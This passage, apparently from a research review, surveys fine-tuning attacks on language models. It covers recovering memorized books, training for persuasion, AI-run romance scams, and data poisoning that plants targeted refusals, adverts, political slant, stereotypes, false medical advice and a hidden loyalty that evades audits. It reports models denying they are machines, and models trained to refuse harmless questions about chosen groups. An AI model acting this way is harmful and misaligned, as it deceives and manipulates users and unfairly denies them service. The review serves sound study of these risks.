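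### Was the text already in the model?

None of the 51 books was in the Murakami training data, so a model that recites 394 consecutive words of *Coraline* must have learned them before fine-tuning. OpenAI's biology training, by contrast, was meant to add a skill. Liu and colleagues had to explain why training on Murakami's novels would make a model recite other books.

The researchers varied the training data and tested each version on *The Handmaid's Tale*. On all three models, training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as training on Murakami's, but training on machine-written short stories did not. After training on the stories, GPT-4o's coverage was 19.4%, compared with 72.3% after Murakami, and its longest passage was 18 words, the same as before fine-tuning.

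Woolf's novels are widely available online, so they were almost certainly in the models' pre-training data, while the machine-written stories probably were not. Both cases used the same kind of summaries and task, so the task alone can't explain the result. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text a model has already learned makes the rest of what it has stored accessible again.

The control, which trained models on machine-written stories, is less clean than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues report that it produced virtually no long passages, which is true of GPT-4o, but Gemini produced a passage of 64 words and DeepSeek one of 90, with coverage of 28.2% and 20.3%. Cooper points out that a score of 19.4% cannot be treated as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book elsewhere. Real novels may also teach a model to write more like a novelist, which would raise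 the number of short matches even without memorization. The remaining evidence is the long passages, which were far more numerous after training on real novels. GPT-4o wrote 551 passages of more than 20 words from *The Handmaid's Tale* after training on Murakami. All of these results come from a single, very famous test book.

Llama 3.1 405B gives more direct evidence because Meta published both the base model, which has had only pre-training, and the instruction-tuned model, which has also learned to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Liu and colleagues tested both on the same books, then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on Murakami.

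| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base | up to 92.0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The base model had clearly memorized the books. Instruction tuning made them hard to extract, and further fine-tuning on novels by other authors made most of the books extractable again. The same happened with two French novels, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English. A little fine-tuning removes refusals in much the same way. The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from.

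The source of the books is less certain. Eighty of the 81 appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections. Liu and colleagues also searched two large collections of web pages for the longest extracted passages, and 61% were missing. Many were missing only because of details such as the style of quotation marks. Ignoring punctuation and capital letters reduced the figure to 26%, and to about 13% for passages of more than 150 words. The web collections don't contain the whole web, so the evidence that companies trained on complete pirated copies is strong but circumstantial.

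The three models also memorized the same parts of the same books. Their coverage scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher. Since three companies built the models separately, the most likely reason is that they trained them on largely the same text.

### An upload that looks like ordinary work

Novelists and software companies have good reasons to train a model to turn an outline into prose, and commercial writing assistants already do this. The training data contains no harmful requests and nothing that a filter for violence or malware is meant to catch. A provider could compare uploads with a list of copyrighted books, which would catch training data made from Murakami's novels but miss data made from Woolf's, since hers wouldn't be on the list. Testing the finished model with harmful requests wouldn't reveal the problem either.

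Somebody who trains a model to write in a favourite author's style could publish that author's sentences by accident, because the fine-tuned models often wrote out a different part of the book from the one the summary described. For GPT-4o, this was true of 39.9% of the matching passages longer than 20 words. Summaries of 23 different excerpts from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* all produced the same passage.

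The safeguard that still worked was an output filter, which checks a model's text before the user sees it. Fine-tuning changes the model but not a filter that runs after it. Gemini often returned an empty reply with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation, naming the book and the position of the matching text. For *A Game of Thrones*, where this happened, the longest passage recovered from Gemini was 109 words, compared with 444 for GPT-4o and 452 for DeepSeek.

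The filter was far from complete. It was also triggered by *Sapiens*, Yuval Noah Harari's history of humankind, yet Gemini still reached 85.1% coverage of that book, with one passage of 445 words. Liu and colleagues infer from the filter that Google keeps copies of these books on its servers. That may be true, but a filter could also work from digital fingerprints of the text. Such filters can't prevent extraction from downloaded copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama.

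Liu and colleagues ask why people would respect a paywall if an AI system will deliver the text. Cooper replies that anyone using this method to steal a book would already need a copy, since the summaries came from its pages. The output is a mass of fragments, mixed with invented text and partly out of order, and sorting them requires the original. Cooper estimates that generating the text cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book. The fine-tuning cost about $300.

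This seems to be an accurate account of the experiment, and it makes the method a poor way to pirate a novel. Prompting Llama 3.1 70B with the opening of *Harry Potter* would work much better. The method suits a litigant, who already has the book and wants to show that the model has memorized it. According to Cooper, people suing or planning to sue AI companies have asked about using the paper as evidence.

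### What the courts have said about outputs

US law permits some copying without the copyright owner's permission as fair use. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to qualify if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose.

Two federal judges in California ruled on training with books in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Anthropic later settled with the authors. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. He added that a flood of competing AI-written works could count against fair use, but that the plaintiffs in this case had not produced evidence of one.

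Both judges considered what the models gave their users. Alsup noted that Anthropic had put filtering software between Claude and the public, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. Chhabria noted that Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to make it recite. Liu and colleagues argue that their results undermine this reasoning. If fine-tuning lets users bypass the safeguards, they say, a model's outputs could replace the books and harm their market. They compare this to the Google Books case, in which the court approved Google's scanning of whole books partly because its security was good.

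The rulings partly support that argument, but the paper overstates them when it says that courts made fair use depend on adequate safeguards. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege infringing outputs, so Alsup did not need to decide how good the filters had to be. The Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training is closer to the paper's position. It says that the amount copied should weigh less heavily against a developer whose model has effective limits on reproducing protected text.

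Evidence of stored copies may matter more outside the United States. In November 2025 the English High Court rejected a claim by Getty Images, a photo agency, that Stability AI's image model was itself an infringing copy. The court's reason was that the model did not store the pictures it had learned from. Liu and colleagues suggest that a court with proof of stored copies might decide differently, and could then apply its own country's law to a model trained elsewhere.

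The Third Circuit was the first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, and it ruled against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence had used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, to train a legal search engine. On September 29, 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to use them for a very similar purpose and compete directly with Westlaw.

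ROSS asked the court to consider that its search engine produced only non-infringing outputs, according to the questions listed on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* page, but it still lost. A model that never reproduces its training text can therefore still infringe, at least when the finished product competes with the material it was trained on. Extraction would then be less decisive for authors than the argument over *Bartz* and *Kadrey* suggests.

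The ruling's reach is disputed. Montgomery-Reeves called *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* an ordinary copyright case. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, says in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that companies with chatbots should take the ruling as a warning. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), says that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

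The next test may be the combined copyright lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, where the defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule for them without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief arguing that the defendants are wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. Sag (2026) takes the other side in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, a proposed brief dated October 29. He argues that the court should judge how transformative a model is by its outputs "under realistic conditions". Under that standard, the court would probably give little weight to text extracted from a specially trained model with 100 attempts per excerpt, and more to a novelist's writing assistant reciting Rushdie unprompted. As of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

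## Persuasion, impersonation and scams

An attacker who wants a model to change people's minds, or to gain their trust and then take their money, needs data on how people react to messages, because only those reactions show whether a message works. Two experiments trained models on such data and then tested them on people. Their results conflict on which kind of training helps.

### Learning from conversations that worked

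Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 models. Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average. Most participants talked to a model instructed to argue for the position, while a control group chatted with one about something non-political, such as cats and dogs. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

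Hackenburg and colleagues used the first round of conversations as training data. For SFT, they selected conversations that had moved people further than expected. They built a statistical model to predict each person's final rating from the starting rating, age, politics and similar facts, and scored each conversation by how far the actual rating exceeded the prediction. If the model predicted 47 and the person finished at 60, the conversation scored 13. They dropped the conversations held by the weakest models, kept the top-scoring quarter of the rest, and trained two open-weight Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate 9,270 of them.

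Their second method fine-tuned GPT-4o, through OpenAI's hosted service, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a conversation will persuade the person. The persuading model, whose weights were unchanged, wrote 12 versions of each reply, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o acted as a judge (a reward model), picking the version it predicted would be most persuasive.

Without either method, the two Llama models moved people by 7.3 points on average. Imitation added a statistically insignificant 0.26 points, and the judge added 2.32. The judge raised the 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.63 points on average to closed models such as GPT-4.5. The researchers suggest that these models give more uniform replies, which leaves the judge less to choose from.

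The judge also made the models less truthful, reducing the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, whereas imitation increased it by 4.89 points. Another model checked the claims in every conversation, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims appears to matter more, since each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion. AISI, whose researchers helped run the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* (2025) that a model that keeps adding facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. The judge added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32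 points, so it must also have chosen replies that were better in other ways.

An attacker could get a similar gain without any training. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as possible, added 2.29 points. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added 0.43. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Of their claims, 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% for the average combination.

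### Training on written arguments

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026). In their experiment, 835 people in the United States read short texts on ten questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and rated their agreement before and after each one. One group read a single neutral sentence stating the position, while the others read arguments a model had tailored to their profiles.

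Three of the models were successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers made the first from an existing abliterated copy, which still refused to write persuasively, by training it on text from conspiracy websites until it complied. The second had further SFT on Anthropic's public collection of claims and arguments. The third also had preference training to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. The fifth group read arguments by GPT-4.

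| What participants read | Average change in agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| Conspiracy-trained model | 0.103 | 0.251 |
| The same, with persuasive SFT | 0.178 | 0.257 |
| The same, with SFT and preference training | 0.185 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | 0.202 |

The standard deviation measures how widely individual changes spread around the average. Researchers use it to express the gap between two groups as an effect size, Cohen's d:

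d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation of the two groups combined

The gap between persuasive SFT and conspiracy training alone is 0.178 − 0.103, or about 0.076 from the unrounded figures. Dividing it by the combined standard deviation of about 0.254 gives a d of 0.30, which is between the usual benchmarks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). If the changes followed a bell curve, which they did only roughly, a random reader of the SFT model's texts would shift further than a random reader of the conspiracy model's texts about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

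Preference training added almost nothing (d = 0.03). But with about 175 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the experiment could have missed a gain nearly as large as the one from SFT. Dalmiere and colleagues say that their result does not show that the two models are equally persuasive.

Their follow-up analysis, which estimates the effects separately for people with different starting opinions, probably contains an error. For a typical participant, it puts the preference-trained model 0.121 below the SFT model, although the two models' averages in the table are nearly equal. The researchers may have mislabelled the comparison, because 0.121 almost exactly matches the gap between the neutral sentence and the SFT model. The averages don't depend on this analysis.

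### Why the two studies disagree

The biggest difference between the studies is probably their baselines. In the UK study, the Llama models could already hold a normal conversation before the study's training and were instructed to persuade. They learned from conversations by other models with the same instructions, and seem to have picked up the better models' accuracy but not their persuasiveness. Dalmiere and colleagues' baseline was a model they had just trained to write like a conspiracy website, and almost any practice at writing ordinary arguments might have improved it. They didn't give the same persuasive SFT to an ordinary model, so their experiment can't separate learning to persuade from unlearning a bad style.

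In the UK study, GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points with a 200-word message and by 3.6 points more in conversation. A model in conversation can answer the objection a person has just raised, and the judge could choose a better reply at every turn, while a written message has only one chance to persuade.

The data for telling good arguments from bad ones was also unequal. The judge learned from more than 56,000 conversations. Anthropic's collection has 1,294 arguments about 56 claims, and Dalmiere and colleagues drew their preference pairs from the same arguments they had already used for SFT, so the last stage gave the model little new information.

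GPT-4's arguments did no better than a single neutral sentence (d = −0.01), even though it had instructions to persuade and knew each reader's profile. This is hard to reconcile with the UK study, where a short written message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points. Either GPT-4's texts were unusually weak or the smaller experiment was poor at detecting persuasion, in which case its other comparisons are less reliable too. The smaller experiment also wasn't preregistered, while the UK study was. The UK study is therefore the better guide, and it suggests that an attacker can gain a few points by training a model on people's reactions, mostly because the model learns to choose among replies.

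Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. But the researchers paid people to take part, and nobody knows how many would otherwise spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale.

### Records of changed minds

The data used to fine-tune a model for persuasion consists of arguments and a record of how they affected people's opinions. A provider could in principle recognise the harmful examples used to remove refusals, but a file of persuasive conversations contains only people discussing subjects such as taxes, housing or school lessons, with a number for the change in opinion after each conversation. A charity, a public health campaign or an advertising agency could upload the same file for an honest purpose.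 The harm depends on what the model later argues for and whether it admits to being a machine, and neither appears in the data.

OpenAI saw even less, because its hosted service trained only the judge, a model that predicts reactions. An attacker could then use the judge to steer a different model on another company's machines.

These records are expensive to collect because somebody has to ask thousands of people for their opinions before and after a conversation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes an RL method that uses a language model to simulate the listener instead. The method rewards the persuading model after each turn according to how far the simulated listener's beliefs have moved, so it needs no records of real people at that stage.

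Whether such training transfers to real people depends on how closely the simulation resembles them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that ordinary language models playing a listener scored 64 on a test of human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference. A model trained on such listeners could learn tricks that work only on them. The study's own simulated listener, which explicitly tracks its beliefs, scored 81. That makes training without human records look more feasible, although a model trained on a realistic listener might still fail to persuade people.

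### Willingness to argue for harmful things

A persuasive model is of little use to an extremist if it refuses to argue for extremism. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) measures how often models try to persuade. One model is asked to persuade a second, which plays a doubtful user, and a third decides whether each of the first model's messages is an attempt at persuasion. The test has 600 topics in six categories, from harmless opinions about food to violence and human trafficking. The third model agreed with the majority of three human judges on 84% of a sample of messages.

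GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 clearly harmful topics, but it refused all 100 when the researchers turned them into direct requests for help. A safety test made up only of direct requests would therefore have missed the problem.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, using a version of the method that Murphy and colleagues used to remove refusals. Before the attack, the model refused 9% to 39% of persuasion requests, depending on the kind of harm. Afterwards it refused 0% to 2%, and it attempted persuasion on at least 93% of topics for every kind of harm. Attackers often didn't need the fine-tuning, since the original model was already willing in most cases.

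Newer models differ widely in how often they attempt to persuade people on clearly harmful topics. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (February 2026) reported attempt rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the results show that a company can train this behavior out and that it can return in a later release.

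In these tests, the model is instructed to persuade. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, removed that instruction and counted how often a model still pushed a doubtful user towards a claim. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the same Anthropic collection of arguments without its 280 deceptive ones, which left 1,014 truthful arguments on uncontroversial subjects. For comparison, they trained another copy on deliberately malicious answers.

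| Kind of claim | Original model | After truthful, harmless arguments | After malicious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The rise for conspiracy theories is far too large to be due to chance, given 100 claims in each category. The rise from 0% to 4% is weaker evidence, because a gap that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time. Chang and colleagues tested one small model with one set of arguments and used another model as the judge. They also counted only arguments in favour of each claim, so a model that had started arguing more both for and against claims would look one-sided.

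The result resembles emergent misalignment, but the training examples were true and harmless. The original model usually set out several views. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to take a side, even on subjects the training examples didn't cover. A company that fine-tunes a sales assistant could cause the same change without knowing it. An attacker who trains a model to persuade may find that it also argues unprompted, which users might notice.

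### Seven days of texting

Scams persuade people more through trust than through argument. In romance-baiting, the scammer befriends or courts a victim over weeks of text messages and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do the befriending.

The researchers told volunteers they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was actually an AI agent. Both partners followed a daily plan adapted from scammers' playbooks. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fraudulent investment platform. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to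 80% of their messages.

About ten volunteers installed the app the AI recommended, and four installed the human's. Because the same volunteers dealt with both partners, the significance of this difference depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and if none of them did, about 18%. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The result on trust is firmer, and the researchers' modest conclusion that a model can keep up its side of such a friendship for a week seems sound.

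The agent used two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, without further fine-tuning, since models have no reason to refuse friendly conversation. It combined them with written instructions and software that kept notes on earlier chats, delayed replies and added typing mistakes.

The providers' safeguards offered little protection for the same reason. The researchers asked three models, each playing the agent's character, five questions about whether they were machines, 20 times per question. None of the 300 answers revealed that the model was a machine. The researchers also ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through three commercial filters. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but always because it misclassified an innocent message. The other two flagged 2% or less, also wrongly. But Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 97.6% of invented tax scams, which contain threats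 and demands for money.

Fine-tuning might still help a scammer who wants a cheap model that no provider can switch off. Scam operations probably also have the records needed for persuasion training, since they know which conversations ended in a payment. The experiment didn't test this, and its results suggest that a fine-tuned model may gain an attacker little more trust than an ordinary commercial model would.

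### Posing as someone in particular

The agent in the WhatsApp study played invented characters, and some volunteers briefly became suspicious. Nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion, and one accepted the excuse that the partner was typing between work projects. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one, compared with the 11 expected from guessing. The conversations evidently contained clues, but the volunteers used them only once they knew to look for an AI.

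Impersonating a real person is harder, because the victim may know how that person writes. An employee can compare a fake message from the company's director with earlier, real ones. Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage over instructions here, since SFT teaches a model whatever its examples have in common, including favourite phrases, sentence length and punctuation habits. Liu and colleagues relied on this when they trained models to turn plot summaries into Haruki Murakami's prose. An impersonator would need only the target's emails or posts, and a provider could not distinguish that upload from one for a ghostwriting tool the director had ordered. The result of 20 out of 22 is weak evidence of how often colleagues would spot such a model, because the volunteers were choosing between two strangers.

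Criminals also sell chatbots to one another. Kowal and colleagues mention FraudGPT, which press reports linked to scams in 2023, but the name of such a product doesn't show how its seller made it. The seller might have fine-tuned an open-weight model, or might pass each question to somebody else's model with a few added instructions. Buyers see only the replies, so a seller has little reason to pay for training if instructions produce good enough answers.

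The evidence suggests that scam operations use ordinary AI tools. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to work there. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Managers handed out prompts that had worked well. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the kind of texting that a model could take over, but none of the insiders described a scam that ran without human operators. They said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

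## Models trained to refuse or mislead on chosen subjects

Attackers can also use over-refusal by training a model to decline ordinary questions only for chosen people or subjects. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained models to do this in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*.

### Adding refusals

The attacker trains a LoRA adapter, shares it on a public site as a general-purpose assistant, and waits for a developer to build on it. The main training set had 10,000 examples, of which 8,500 were ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 300 were genuine safety examples. In the other 1,200, the assistant refused harmless requests about a chosen group and answered similar requests about other groups. The researchers trained separate versions to refuse requests about men or the Democratic Party, or requests from gamers or lawyers.

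Four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters refused 88% to 91% of harmless test questions on the chosen subject, averaged across the four targets, and about 2% of other questions. With a smaller share of the data poisoned (2%), Llama 2 7B still refused 68% of the targeted questions. When the researchers narrowed the target to the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data, or 20 examples in a set of 10,000, was enough for a refusal rate of 73%.

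### Demographic parity difference

The researchers measured the resulting bias with the demographic parity difference, which compares how often two groups get a favourable outcome:

ΔDP = | share of group A with a favourable outcome − share of group B with a favourable outcome |

Suppose a clinic's chatbot answers 304 of 400 questions (76%) from patients of one ethnic group and 1,584 of 1,600 questions (99%) from other patients. Its overall refusal rate is only 5.6% (112 of 2,000 questions), so a manager who watches that rate might not worry.

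The measure doesn't account for why the groups differ. If one group asked more often for dangerous doses of a drug, even a fair chatbot would refuse that group more often. The researchers avoided this problem by giving the model the same questions or résumés for every group and changing only the ethnicity or university.

They then built applications on the poisoned models. These are the results with 1% of the data poisoned:

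| Application | Model | Target | Refused or rejected, target | Refused or rejected, others | Reported ΔDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbot (ChatDoctor) | Llama 7B | South Asian patients | 23% | Very few | 23 points |
| Résumé screening | Llama 2 13B | Stanford graduates | 27% | 2% | 27 points |
| Nine other chat tasks, such as career advice | Llama 2 7B | One ethnic group | Up to 40% | Under 10% | Up to 38 points |

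By the definition above, the résumé figure should be 25 points, because 2% of the other candidates were also rejected. Each of the first two rows is based on 100 test cases per group, so the chatbot's 23% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 32%.

The medical chatbot was still biased after further fine-tuning on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. In another test, a poisoned Llama 2 still refused about a quarter of the questions about men or the Democratic Party after training on 1,000 examples about cricket.

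The résumé case is more worrying because the victim never sees a refusal. The model summarises each résumé, then judges the candidate from the summary. If it refuses to write the summary, the candidate seems to have no qualifications and gets an ordinary rejection.

### Why the data looks like safety training

Refusals in a fine-tuning set can be legitimate, since a bank may want its assistant to decline medical questions. Al Mamun and colleagues put the usual share of safety examples at about 3% of the set, so another 1% of polite refusals added by an attacker doesn't look out of place.

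The poisoned models also passed a refusal test, scoring 87 to 96 out of 100 for safety on 200 harmful prompts, and were about as helpful as clean models on general questions. Output filters don't catch these models either, because they look for harmful text and a refusal contains none.

The researchers tried three defences designed for poisoned models:

- PEFTGuard, which inspects an adapter's weights, classified all ten of their poisoned adapters as harmless. It caught adapters poisoned in other ways.
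- A detector that reads the model's activations caught 98% to 100% of prompts that set off ordinary backdoors, but scored only 5% to 13% on this attack. The researchers call these figures accuracies. A detector that called every prompt harmless would score 50% on their balanced test, so they are probably the share of poisoned prompts that it caught.
- Discarding the half of the training data that the model found hardest to learn removed 48% of the poisoned examples, no better than discarding half at random.

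The second test was hard because the detector had been trained on refusals about men but had to recognise refusals about the Democratic Party.

Al Mamun and colleagues explain these failures by how little the model has to change. Let p be how often the original model gives a certain kind of reply and a be how often the attacker wants it. The smallest change that achieves this, measured as a distance between the old and new probabilities, is

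D = a × ln(a / p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) / (1 − p))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker wants a particular reply 90% of the time. If that reply is a refusal, and the original model refuses such questions 2% of the time, D is 3.2. If it is a false answer that the original model gives 0.01% of the time, D is 8.0, and changing the wording of the answer adds to it. Refusal doesn't always have the lower D, although the paper's proposition comes close to implying that it does. If the original model gives a slanted answer 30% of the time, raising that to 90% gives a D of only 0.8, plus whatever any rewording adds.

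Checking refusals by hand seems practical for a dataset of this size, though the researchers consider it impractical at scale. With 1% poison and 3% safety data, 10,000 examples contain 400 refusals, and a person who spends half a minute on each would finish in under three and a half hours. Refusals of harmless questions about one group would stand out. This check helps a company that trains on data from a contractor, but not a developer who downloads a finished adapter and never receives the data.

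The experiments used small models, the newest of which was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers generated the training questions and many of the test questions with GPT models, so real users may phrase their questions differently and get fewer refusals. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system, but does need the victim to choose the attacker's adapter over many others. The researchers also tested federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. When one of ten participants was malicious, the shared model refused 59% of targeted questions.

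### Adverts and opinions

Users can tell when a model refuses to answer, but a slanted answer looks helpful. In 2022, before current chatbots, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warned of "propaganda-as-a-service", in which a trigger word makes a model slant its output.

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) biased a model without using a trigger word. They added 25 poisoned examples to a set of 10,000 and fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on it. The model then advertised an invented shopping company in 69.4% of its summaries of product reviews and never in its other tasks. Its scores on a sample of general knowledge questions hardly changed. When the researchers trained a smaller model on the first model's answers, the smaller one inserted the advert in 76.9% of summaries, so a developer could inherit the bias without using the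 poisoned data.

Screening the data didn't reveal the adverts. The poisoned examples read more fluently than the clean ones, and a model that rated examples for bias gave both the same low scores. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest writing rules for each task, such as a rule that a review summary may not recommend another product. That rule would catch this advert, but someone would have to think of it beforehand.

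Slanting a model's opinions also takes little data, and the slant can spread to other subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The data passed moderation. The model moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects missing from the training data. Training it on left-leaning answers instead moved it to the left. The fine-tuned model's score on a mathematics test stayed within one point of the original's.

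Even fifty examples of ordinary workplace advice that explained individual problems in terms of wider structures moved the model about 90% as far to the left as the openly left-leaning economics answers did. A company could therefore slant its own assistant by accident. Gemma 3 12B shifted about a fifth as far to the right as GPT-4.1 and about half as far to the left. A model judged the answers, and its political bias may have affected the scores, but a multiple-choice opinion survey also showed small shifts in the expected directions.

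As with emergent misalignment, an attacker who wants only to change a model's views on tax could be exposed if the change spreads to other subjects. When asked neutral questions about its opinion of various groups, the original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer, but the version trained on right-leaning economics did so 28% of the time.

An attacker can also make a model biased against a particular group. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes planting stereotypes in Llama 3.1 8B through training text that looked harmless. The share of answers that GPT-4o judged biased rose from 20.4% to 46.8% for a stereotype about religion, from 20.4% to 70.0% for one about race, and from 18.8% to 80.4% for one about social class. Scores on tests of reasoning and coding changed by about 0.1 points. Training in the opposite, flattering direction raised the share of biased answers by less than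 5 points, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the large increases.

### Chosen falsehoods

Al Mamun and colleagues suppressed medical answers. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to give wrong ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on summaries of 1,000 patients' hospital notes, paired with either sound or harmful advice, and tested it on data from 200 other patients.

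| Advice | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends a dangerous combination of drugs | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The poisoned model also gave reasons, for example explaining how a vaccine might worsen the patient's existing illness. Unlike a doctor, a patient probably couldn't check such a reason.

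Yang and colleagues report that the poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on three medical examinations. That is broadly right, but the model trained against vaccines scored 69.9% on one of them, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart, a gap too large to be chance. A buyer wouldn't have the clean model for comparison. The attack also needed far more poisoned data than the attacks that planted refusals or adverts. These models were trained only on harmful answers, and smaller shares of harmful answers had weaker effects.

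A model trained to believe a falsehood is more likely to maintain it under questioning if it is plausible. To study how well developers can control what a model believes, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model kept plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong account of how Roman concrete repairs itself, even when a second model argued against them for four turns. It also used them in related tasks. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F would write that temperature into code for an oven.

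Models trained on blatant falsehoods did not apply them consistently. One trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An attacker who shares a model with a planted false fact would therefore do best to choose an obscure one, which users would also be least likely to check.

### A hidden loyalty

A model can also learn an aim that it pursues only in certain conversations. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. This encouragement appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to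 trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

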